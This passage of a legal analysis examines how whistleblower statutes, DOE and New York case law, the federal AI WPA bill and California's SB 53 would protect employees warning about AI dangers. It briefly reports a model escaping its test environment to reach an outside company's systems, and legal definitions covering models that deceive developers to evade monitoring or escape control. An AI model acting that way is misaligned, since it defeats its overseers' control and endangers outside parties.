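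An employee may be able to avoid this problem, because one ordinary contract is enough to make a company a contractor, and the danger clause does not require the danger to relate to a particular contract. On the day of the Pentagon awards, xAI also said that it had joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a list of suppliers from which federal offices can buy, according to Fortune (2025). If xAI holds a schedule contract itself, its employees can rely on section 4712 however a court treats the Pentagon agreement.

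Neither statute covers a disclosure that relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or a disclosure of information that an employee discovered while working on a contract for one. An engineer who finds a danger while adapting a model for the NSA would have to use section 3234, the whistleblower law for intelligence employees, which has covered contractors' staff since 2018.

The contractor statutes may already protect many people at large AI companies who warn the government of a danger, including some who have never worked on a government project. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that AI employees have "no dedicated whistleblower protections", which was right about federal laws written for AI.

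### The Energy Department's decisions

The Energy Department's published decisions show how an agency outside the Board's system handles the phrase. Contractors run most of the department's facilities and employ far more people than it does, according to a rulemaking notice on govinfo. The department created its own programme for their staff in part 708 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The department's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* describes the protections as "similar to those in" the WPA.

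Part 708 covers a substantial and specific danger "to employees or to public health or safety". It therefore states that danger to employees counts, a question the Board had to decide for itself in the sandblasting case. Administrative judges in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals decide Part 708 cases, and the office's director can review their decisions.

#### A hostile colleague and a slippery car park

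In the Department of Energy case *In the Matter of Dalena Tripplet* (2024), a manager at a training centre on the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state said that an instructor's hostility had made her ill and that she felt unsafe at work. The judge applied the three Chambers factors, taking them from a 2011 decision by the office that drew on Chambers 2008. The judge found that Tripplet had given too little detail about the illness to assess the harm or its likelihood, and added that stress from such a conflict would probably not be substantial even if she had described it better.

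*In the Matter of Curtis Hall II* (Thompson, 2025) applied the factors one by one. Hall was an instrument technician at a Hanford building that stores highly radioactive capsules under water. On his first day, he noticed algae in the water that ran from an outdoor cooling unit across a sloping car park. He warned that somebody could slip and be seriously hurt or killed.

Thompson, the administrative judge, accepted that a fall could happen at any time and might be fatal. But the wet patch was easy to see and avoid, orange cones stood beside it, and managers had workers sweep it. A safety specialist testified that nobody had slipped, although Hall said he once had, without falling or reporting it. Thompson found the likelihood "very low" and held that no reasonable person could have thought this a substantial and specific danger. Much as in Abrahamsen's case about strokes, the low likelihood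 of harm outweighed how soon it could happen and how serious it could be.

Hall also objected when colleagues cut a replacement flow switch to fit a pool that held the capsules. He feared that the switch would fail, the water would drain and the exposed capsules would cause a nuclear accident. Thompson found that Hall had misunderstood what the switch did. Hall had attended the briefing for the job but never asked to see the written instructions, which would have shown that engineers had approved the change. This reasoning follows *Lachance*, since Hall could readily have learned of the approval.

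Thompson cited Chambers 2010, through an earlier Energy Department decision, for the rule that "remote dangers, which may or may not occur" do not qualify. Taken literally, that wording has the same fault as the old summary of Herman. It did not affect the outcome because Hall's evidence of likelihood was so weak.

#### A ruling for an employee

Stephen Christopher won under section 4712 in September 2026, but not on the danger standard. He was deputy manager of a records project at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. He told the president of his employer, TFE, and the department's inspector general that a records manager had been destroying federal records without proper authority. TFE put him on leave the day after he told managers about his complaints to federal agencies, and dismissed him about two weeks later.

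The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) ordered TFE to pay Christopher $185,819 in back pay, interest and legal fees. The department declined to reinstate him because he had later pleaded no contest to attempted fraud against another employer. It held that his reports about records were protected as disclosures of lawbreaking, so it did not need to discuss danger. It rejected his complaints about timekeeping because he identified neither a rule the company had broken nor a serious effect on the contract.

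The decision relies heavily on federal employment cases. It takes the test of reasonable belief from *Lachance* and the three questions about the employer's defence from *Carr*, and it uses several Board decisions on whether a disclosure contributed to a dismissal. Congress had written section 1221(e) into section 4712, so the department had a good reason to follow those cases on burdens of proof. The department also adopted the test of reasonable belief, although that test is not in section 1221(e).

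The inspector general took more than six years to report on Christopher's complaint, although the statute normally allows 180 days. Employees who can afford to sue have good reason to do so once the 210 days have passed.

The Energy Department's decisions are good evidence that another tribunal can apply the Board's framework, even where the wording differs slightly. They are much weaker evidence of how that tribunal would treat a strong warning. Tripplet gave almost no facts and Hall was mistaken about his, so both would probably have lost under the broad reading too.

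### New York before and after 2022

New York's courts developed the meaning of the phrase largely on their own. Until 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law protected employees who reported a violation of law, but only if the violation "creates and presents" a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety. (The legislature later added health care fraud.) A New York employee needed both a violation and a danger, while either is enough under the WPA.

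In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused to protect an employee who had reported fraudulent billing. Such fraud was illegal but did not endanger anyone's health or safety.

The same court narrowed the law further in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996). Frank Bordell had worked on radiation safety at an atomic laboratory that the company ran for the Energy Department. The court held that he had to prove an actual violation of law, not just a reasonable belief in one. Under the WPA or Part 708, he would not have lost protection because of a reasonable mistake.

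New York judges also read "public" more narrowly than the Board did. Many required a threat to the public at large and rejected claims from employees who had reported harm to one patient or client. An intermediate appeals court was less strict in *Villarin v. Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012). It allowed a claim to proceed from a nurse whom a private school had dismissed after she reported that one pupil might be a victim of abuse at home.

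Two years later, in *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014), the Court of Appeals made it easier to start a case. The chief operating officer of a charity for people with disabilities had told public agencies about problems, including with fire safety and the care of residents. The court held that her court complaint had to identify the practices she objected to, but did not have to name the law the charity had allegedly broken. She would still have to prove a violation later.

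An amendment that took effect in January 2022 separated the two requirements. Section 740 now protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice either breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety. The amendment also extended protection to former employees and many independent contractors, gave people two years to sue instead of one, and allowed jury trials. Under the current wording, Bordell would need only a reasonable belief in a violation or a danger.

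The law protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, but employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. One exception applies where there is "an imminent and serious danger" to public health or safety. This wording suggests that a substantial and specific danger need not be imminent, since the legislature would otherwise have had little reason to include the word "imminent" in the exception.

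The change matters for AI because much of what worries people in the industry is legal. Wilson and colleagues observe that, in most states, courts have protected private whistleblowers only if they could identify a specific statutory violation. AI engineers in New York faced a similar obstacle until 2022.

### Whether borrowed words keep their old meaning

When courts and agencies have settled the meaning of a provision and Congress repeats its language in a new statute, judges generally presume that Congress wanted the settled meaning too. Lawyers who want to use the Board's cases under another statute will appeal to this canon, or rule of thumb for interpreting legislation. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, said in a 1947 lecture that a word transplanted from another legal source "brings the old soil with it". The Supreme Court applied the canon to disability law in *Bragdon v.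 Abbott* (1998).

The canon applies only if the words had a settled meaning when the legislature borrowed them. New York borrowed them in 1984, when there was very little case law on them. Congress amended the defence contractor statute in January 2008, a few weeks before the Federal Circuit announced the Chambers factors, so neither legislature can have had those factors in mind.

Section 4712 is a much better candidate. Congress passed it in January 2013, after all three main Chambers rulings. Congress was plainly paying attention to this body of law, because it rewrote parts of the defence statute on the same day and had overturned four of the Federal Circuit's whistleblower precedents only weeks earlier, in the 2012 Act, which left Chambers alone.

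A company could answer that one appeals court cannot settle a phrase's meaning for the whole country. In *Jama v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2005), the Supreme Court refused to presume that Congress had adopted a reading that only two appeals courts supported. The company could add that Congress incorporated section 1221(e) into section 4712 by name, but not the WPA's definitions, such as its test of reasonable belief.

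The first answer is weaker here than it was in *Jama*, because for decades Congress had sent nearly all these appeals to the Federal Circuit, so other courts had few chances to agree or disagree. The second has some force, but courts must give the words "reasonably believes" some meaning, and the observer test is the obvious choice. The canon therefore gives a judge good reason to use the Chambers factors under section 4712. It can't resolve questions that courts never decided in the old cases, such as how probable a disaster must be.

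The record outside the civil service supports only a modest version of the canon. The Energy Department follows the federal cases because its programme resembles the WPA and its judges know that law well. New York's courts interpreted the same adjectives for decades without building on the Board's decisions, largely because the legislature had attached the phrase to a violation. The 2022 amendment brought the state law much closer to the WPA, so the federal cases are now more useful there. But a New York judge looking for the phrase's old meaning will find the state's own precedents first, including the ones about the public at large.

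### Which tribunals must follow the Federal Circuit

A precedent binds only the courts and agencies below the court that set it. For most of these laws, courts and agencies may therefore follow the Federal Circuit's decisions if they find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to.

| Law | Who decides first | Where the case can go next | Weight of Federal Circuit precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
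| WPA | The Board | Federal Circuit or another federal appeals court | Binds the Board, persuades the other circuits |
| Sections 4712 and 4701 | Head of the agency, after an inspector general's report | District court, or the appeals court for the place of the reprisal | Persuasive |
| Part 708 | Energy Department administrative judge | Director of the same office | Persuasive |
| New York section 740 | State trial court, or a federal court applying state law | State or federal appeals court | Persuasive |

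If a contractor's employee loses a job in San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit would review the case, and it is free to read "substantial and specific" more broadly or narrowly than the Federal Circuit has. Even federal judges must follow the New York Court of Appeals on what New York's section 740 means.

Courts can rely heavily on non-binding precedent when there is little else to cite. The Eleventh Circuit did not have to follow the Federal Circuit in Abrahamsen's WPA case, but it took its foreseeable-future test from that court's decision in Chambers 2008. Because Chambers was not binding, the Eleventh Circuit could choose which part of it to use, and it chose the more generous formula.

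## AI whistleblower laws and bills that borrow the phrase

Many of the engineers who build the most advanced AI models work in California, where the general whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to this kind of gap. They wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

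The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's contracts with departing employees. The company had pressed them to promise never to disparage it, or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but its promise does not bind other companies, and researchers who are free to speak can still be fired for doing so. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) of LawAI, a legal research institute, trace the AI WPA partly to this controversy.

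### The federal bill's wording

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, sponsored the AI WPA. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, and it was still there in July 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

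The bill protects workers who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security".

Besides mentioning national security, the second definition differs from the WPA's danger clause in what the information must show. A federal employee's information must be evidence of a danger, while an AI worker's must concern a company's failure to deal with one. A reasonable belief is enough, because the U.S. Senate bill covers "any conduct" that the worker "reasonably believes constitutes" a violation. But the worker must reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the company failed to deal with it.

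An employee's lawyer could cite the words "may pose" to argue that Congress wanted a lower likelihood of harm than judges have required under the WPA. A company would answer that the danger must still be specific, and that judges already treat likelihood as part of specificity. The company's answer is probably better, since every danger is something that may happen.

The threshold is much lower for security lapses. A lapse qualifies if it "could potentially allow" someone to acquire the technology by theft or other means, even if it puts nobody in danger. An engineer who finds an unlocked server holding the company's best model can report it even if theft is unlikely. The category covers only technology at or above the state of the art at the time, so if the server held a much older model, the engineer would have to show that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific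 danger.

The bill gives employees up to six years to sue in court, or three from when they learned the important facts. But they must first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedures of an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. The bill does not clearly replace that deadline, so an employee who relied on the six-year limit could lose the claim.

### SB 53's two routes

California's SB 53 lets every employee report a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53. It also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a "catastrophic risk".

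The reversed order of the two adjectives probably has no legal effect. The definition of catastrophic risk has a large one. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

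- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The warnings that best fit this definition differ from those that best fit the WPA. A steady loss of ten lives a year should meet the Chambers factors fairly easily, but it falls outside SB 53 because no single incident is big enough. LawAI points out that even hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways. A rare disaster that kills 1,000 people fits SB 53 much better than the WPA, because "foreseeable and material" is a lower standard of risk than "likely". The employee must still show that the resulting danger is specific.

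Only "covered employees" can use this route, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could be read to include anyone who works on information security, because a theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss is a critical safety incident, or only the staff who handle catastrophic risks. On either reading, a programmer who notices a danger while fixing an unrelated fault could be left out. Independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, are also left out.

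Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and quarterly updates to its board. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies them and retaliates.

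Reporting a breach, the other route, may prove more useful. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee can report a failure to do these things. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that the company has not reported such an incident can disclose that without estimating how many people might die.

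| | AI WPA (federal bill) | SB 53 (California law) |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger wording** | Failure to appropriately respond to a "substantial and specific danger" | "Specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| **Minimum harm** | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **Other reports** | Breaches of federal law connected with AI; security lapses | Breaches of any law, by all employees |
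| **Who can report a danger** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| **Outside recipients** | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| **Inside recipients** | Supervisors; colleagues with authority to act | Supervisors; covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
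| **Remedies** | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Damages and court orders; state fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

Neither text expressly protects a disclosure to the press.

A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold shows the difference. A company's tests show that its new model can be tricked into planning and executing cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, and publicly misrepresents the test results.

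Under the AI WPA, an employee who reported to a regulator could cite the weak safeguards as the failure to respond to the danger. SB 53's danger clause would probably not help, because the expected damage is far below $1 billion and LawAI reads the law as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. The false statements might not violate SB 53 either, because its ban covers statements about catastrophic risks and this risk may not count as one. The employee's best option would be to look for a promise that the company made in its safety framework and broke.

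### Other states and a federal override

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect in January 2027. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes their transparency rules as substantially identical to California's. Because companies will have more rules to follow, their employees will have more possible violations to report.

Workers in New York and Illinois depend less on AI legislation for protection when they report dangers that break no law. New York's Section 740 has covered such reports since 2022. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report a good-faith belief that their employer's practices pose a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Neither law requires a risk of 50 casualties or covers only employees who work in AI safety, so an engineer in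 Chicago can have more protection than a colleague at the same company in San Francisco.

Congress could remove some of the state protections. In a December 2025 letter, a coalition of whistleblower groups warned it against overriding state AI laws, arguing that companies could then fire employees at will for raising dangers that no law yet prohibits (Transparency International U.S., 2025).

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It exempts laws of general applicability, so the general whistleblower laws of Illinois, New York and California should survive. SB 53's danger clause is more at risk because it applies only to frontier developers, and the draft counts pre-release safety evaluation as part of development. California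 could reasonably argue that the clause regulates employment. But Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have little guidance in interpreting it.

The draft's whistleblower section is largely copied from the AI WPA and has the same remedies, but it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. Bullock concludes that the section does not protect reports of lawful dangers. It may do so, however, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct under" paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b), and paragraph (8) contains the WPA's danger standard. If the cross-reference brings the WPA's categories into private employment, an AI engineer could report a danger to public health or safety without showing anything about the company's response.

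A company would object that paragraph (8) concerns federal employees and applicants, so a private worker cannot make a disclosure "under" it. But that reading would give the cross-reference almost no effect, because the WPA already protects civil servants, and courts try to avoid readings that make statutory words useless. The engineer has a reasonable argument, but few people would risk a career on it. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section.

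Support for overriding state AI laws seems to have weakened since then. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

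A bipartisan bill from October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would cover many AI companies, but "wrongdoing" may not include a danger that breaks no law.

### Why supporters want the old phrase

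LawAI's researchers want Congress to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, is campaigning for the AI WPA. Bullock and Arnold mainly argue that law follows technology slowly. When the music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, no one knew for certain whether it was legal. Similar services followed, using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle whether they were legal until 2005. AI models change much faster than that. An employee who had to wait for a new rule, or for a court to decide that an old one applied, would often report the danger too late.

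They also argue that the people who build a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks, and that a ban on reprisals puts little burden on companies because it does not delay products or require safety tests. They point out that Congress has already banned reprisals against civil servants, and against railway workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

The evidence cited for the usefulness of such reports comes from financial regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But those whistleblowers received a share of the penalties, and the AI WPA offers no reward. The figures show that insiders have valuable information and will hand it over for money, but they are weak evidence of how many would come forward if the law only protected their jobs.

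Supporters also value the phrase because it is old. Sayidali and colleagues, who want several other changes to the bill, defend the phrase as neither "novel" nor "unusually expansive", and correctly note that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Judges have also used the phrase to reject many warnings, which should reassure people who fear that it would protect every anxious employee. Bullock and Arnold accept that some warnings will be excluded, and expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would "probably not be protected", for better or worse.

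The argument from precedent supports the danger standard better than it supports the AI WPA as written. Bullock calls the bill the "gold standard" and says it protects employees who disclose information about a danger. But the bill's text protects employees who disclose information about a failure to respond to a danger, and no court has tested that wording.

### The company's response as a second hurdle

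The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group, want Congress to delete the untested words. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, a "double evidentiary burden" that no comparable statute imposes. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so lawyers could not advise clients confidently until after years of litigation. Meanwhile, a company could point to almost any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection.

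Sayidali and colleagues describe a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an engineer had warned a regulator beforehand that the test environment was too weak, the company could have replied that the environment was its response and that its security team had approved it. The escape would later have suggested that the engineer was right, but the WPA's test of reasonable belief depends on the information available when the employee spoke.

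The wording also creates a difficulty for the first person to notice a danger. If an engineer discovers that a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent, tells a supervisor the same day and is fired the next, the company had not yet failed to respond to the danger when the engineer reported it. The engineer could argue that the firing was itself an inappropriate response. It was, but it came after the report, and the bill protects information about a failure to respond appropriately. Read literally, the bill gives better protection to someone who waits to see whether managers ignore the problem.

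Gitau and colleagues overstate two points. First, the employee needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, that the response was inadequate, just as with the danger. A company could not rely on measures it had hidden from the employee, at least if courts adopted the WPA's test. Second, other statutes also look at the employer's conduct. The WPA's test depends on what a disinterested observer could conclude from "the actions of the Government", and New York's law refers to an employer's activity, policy or practice.

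There is also a case for the extra words, which require a link to the company's conduct. Companies test their models to find dangerous capabilities, and they find many. Without the link, an employee could claim protection for telling a senator about a capability that colleagues had already found and were competently fixing. The senator would learn little, and the company would need strong evidence to discipline the employee for anything soon afterwards.

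Congress could keep that link without making a judge assess the response by protecting reports that the employer's development or deployment of AI poses a substantial and specific danger. The engineer who found the nerve agent instructions would then be protected on Monday. If colleagues had already fixed the model, the report would probably fail because the danger had passed. This wording would also be closer to New York's and the WPA's. AIWI and CARMA's simpler deletion would achieve much the same result, and either change would be better than the present text.

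Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to anyone with written permission to use a non-public system. Many labs let outside organisations evaluate models before release, often without paying them, but the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A researcher at such an organisation can see that a lab has misreported the results. If the researcher reported this, the bill would stop the organisation from dismissing them, but probably would not stop the lab from cutting off their access. Gitau and colleagues would also add fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

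Gaps of this kind can last for years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress did not close that gap until 2010.

### What employers could object to

Employers had said little in public against the AI WPA by June 2025, when Bullock and Arnold reported no "substantial pushback from industry". *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, explains what employers need to know about the bill. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually a critic of AI regulation, reacted favourably to whistleblower bills like SB 53. These discussions therefore contain no developed industry position to quote, but employers could draw several serious arguments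 from the text of the federal bill.

The first concerns predictability. Safety teams routinely argue about risk, and the bill protects reports to a supervisor, so a manager cannot easily tell a protected report about an inappropriate response from ordinary work. If the manager later wants to dismiss somebody who made a protected report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 gives employers more certainty by listing the types of catastrophe and limiting the group of employees who can report them.

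As LawAI points out, nobody can reliably calculate how many people a new AI risk might kill. A fixed threshold provides certainty, but it makes employees guess whether the number is above 50, and cautious employees will say nothing.

Litigation could also be expensive. If an engineer on $500,000 a year won after three years out of work, double back pay would come to $3 million (2 × $500,000 × 3), before interest, damages and legal costs. The company could not insist on arbitration, and either side could demand a jury. A firm with a few dozen staff might settle a weak claim to avoid the risk. This objection is much weaker for the largest developers. LawAI regards California's $10,000 fine as far too small to deter them.

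Protecting secrets is the hardest problem. A useful warning about a model may include details that a rival would pay for, and the bill lets a worker send information to any member of Congress without requiring the recipient to keep it confidential. Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law could help disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They think the limits on who can receive disclosures address this risk. The limits mostly do, because a worker who gave secrets to a competitor would have no protection.

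Employees also have a reason to want this part clarified, because the bill protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law and attaches confidential test results may fall outside that immunity, and the company could then argue that the report was not a lawful act. Congress could help employees and companies by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger and requiring the agencies that receive them to protect the contents.

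### Evidence that would help to decide

New York offers the best evidence on employers' fears, because private companies there have been subject to a danger clause since 2022. Court records could show how many employees of technology companies have sued over a danger alone, how many of those claims judges dismissed early, and whether any trade secrets leaked after a report to a public body. A large number of weak suits would support a threshold more like SB 53's. If there have been hardly any suits, employers have little to fear, but supporters would have to explain why so few people had used the protection.

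The same cases could help with the dispute over "failure to appropriately respond", because New York's law does not contain those words. A researcher could count how many of the surviving claims would have failed if the employee had also needed a reasonable belief that the employer's response was inadequate. The extra requirement would be a useful filter if it mainly excluded complaints about problems the employer was already fixing, but AIWI and CARMA would be right to want it removed if it excluded the first reports of real hazards.

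It is harder to measure whether protection produces warnings that nobody would otherwise have heard. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish aggregated information about reports from covered employees each year, starting in 2027. A low number of reports could mean that companies are careful or that their employees are afraid. Several AI companies have offices in both San Francisco and New York, so a confidential survey could ask staff doing the same work in each city whether they had kept quiet about a serious danger, and why. If fear of dismissal were a much more common reason in San Francisco, that would be good evidence that the wording of the law affects what employees report.

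## How AI disclosures would fare under the case law

No tribunal appears to have decided yet whether a warning about AI met the danger standard. The closest ruling, from the Federal Circuit on September 22, 2026, favoured a government worker who had criticised an AI tool, but the court relied on the law's separate protection for disclosures of gross mismanagement.

### The benefits tool and the Grok suit

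According to Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, the worker was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist on a temporary government appointment. He joined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in October 2020 to help veterans get decisions on disability benefits sooner. The VA expected its AI tool to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour costs. He tested the tool and found that it "was giving wrong predictions". His analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

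The VA then relaunched the tool with the same classifier. He took his objections to the chief technology officer in May 2021. In July the VA withdrew the tool and removed him, although it had rated his performance "Fully Successful".

The Board dismissed his appeal at the first stage, and the Federal Circuit reversed. The court called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported" and found it plausible that relaunching an unmodified tool on live claims was an error reasonable people could not debate. His data thus met the strict test from White. A concurring opinion warned that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting. More than five years after his removal, he has won only the right to continue his case.

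A danger claim on the same facts would have been harder to make, because a late decision costs a veteran money and the worker would have needed evidence that the delay was hurting people's health. A private engineer with the same data about an insurance company's AI tool would be in a worse position, because the AI WPA has no category for mismanagement.

A California court may be the first to consider a private AI worker's warnings. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok. The court does not appear to have ruled. SB 53 would probably help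 him only if xAI acted against him after the law took effect in January 2026.

### Six predictions

The table gives a prediction for each of six disclosures, inferred from the precedents. The underlying facts are hypothetical, except for a few 2026 events identified in the text.

The danger standard already applies to federal employees, and to staff of federal contractors who make their disclosures to a recipient listed in the contractor statutes. The third column assumes that the employee is in one of these groups.

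| Disclosure | Closest precedent | Danger standard | AI WPA | SB 53's danger clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool misses diagnoses in a named clinic | Parikh | Probably met | Covers the vendor's staff if the vendor responded badly | Not met |
| A chatbot harms minors | Chambers 2010 | Probably met | Probably met if the harm continues | Not met |
| A company will release a model that failed alignment tests | Smart; Johnston if the employee adds detail | Probably not met without more facts | Better chance, still uncertain | Met only if the model could cause a catastrophe |
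| An agent under test attacks real outsiders | Johnston and Wadhwa | Could go either way | Depends on the response | Probably not met |
| A company protects its model weights badly | Miller | Probably not met without more facts | Met, as a security lapse | Met only if theft could lead to a catastrophe |
| Advanced AI may cause extinction | Standley | Not met | Probably not met | Probably not met |

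### Missed diagnoses in an eye clinic

Suppose a VA eye clinic uses an AI tool to read photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness if doctors treat it late. The tool screened 600 patients in three months. A specialist checked the photographs and found that the tool had cleared 11 patients who needed treatment. The clinic's doctors had taken nine months to screen the previous 600 and had wrongly cleared three. A nurse reports these figures to the hospital's director, who moves her to another department.

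She would probably meet the danger standard. Harm is likely and close, because 11 patients have gone home believing that their eyes are healthy. Blindness is clearly serious, since the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted even possible injury to hospital staff as substantial in Wadhwa's case. She has also named the clinic and the tool. The danger comes from the government's actions, because the VA chose to use the tool. The closest precedent is the Board's ruling for Anil Parikh, who had described "systemic problems" of delay and misdiagnosis at one VA hospital, according to FEDweek.

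Chance is a poor explanation for the figures. If the tool and the doctors were equally accurate, the tool would make at least 11 of the 14 errors only about 3 percent of the time. The nurse should still report the number of patients as well as the error rate. A judge might call the tool's added risk of about 1.3 percent per patient (8 ÷ 600) low, as the Board did with the stroke risk in Abrahamsen's case, but would find it harder to dismiss eight more untreated patients every three months at one clinic.

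The VA could answer that the tool does more good than harm. Over nine months it would screen 1,800 patients and wrongly clear 33. The doctors alone would screen 600 and wrongly clear three, leaving 1,200 unscreened. If 5 percent of those 1,200 have the disease, another 60 people would go untreated. On these figures, the tool would cut the number of untreated patients from 63 to 33.

This is a good reason to keep the tool, but it does not remove the danger to the 33. Patients the tool has cleared may not come back for a year, whereas unscreened patients stay on the waiting list. The clinic could also keep the tool and reduce the danger by having a doctor check some of its results. Under the Chambers rulings, an employee may report a danger even if the policy that creates it is sensible.

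#### Errors that nobody can trace

An employee worried about general-purpose chatbots would find it harder to collect such figures. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that VA staff may use with patient information. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. The VA's system for reporting medical errors had no way to identify AI-written notes, so the department could not readily detect a pattern of mistakes.

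In January 2026, the inspector general warned the VA about the risk to patients. An employee who only repeated that warning would resemble the EPA employee in the Senate committee's example, whose general criticism of the agency would not be protected. An employee who named a ward and described five summaries that omitted a patient's allergy could cite the warning as evidence that their belief in a danger was reasonable. The employee would be wise to cite it in the disclosure itself, because the Board in Chambers 2011 gave Teresa Chambers no credit for official reports she had not mentioned.

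The White House budget office requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and manage their risks. This label can also help an employee, because it is evidence that the agency itself expected serious consequences if the tool failed. The VA applied it to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool for writing clinical notes, which therefore requires human oversight and testing before deployment. It did not apply the label to the two chatbots, although staff used them for similar work, and VA leaders compared them to search engines. The missing label should not hurt an employee much, because the VA Office of Inspector General recommended evaluating the chatbots as high-impact and the head of the VA's health system agreed.

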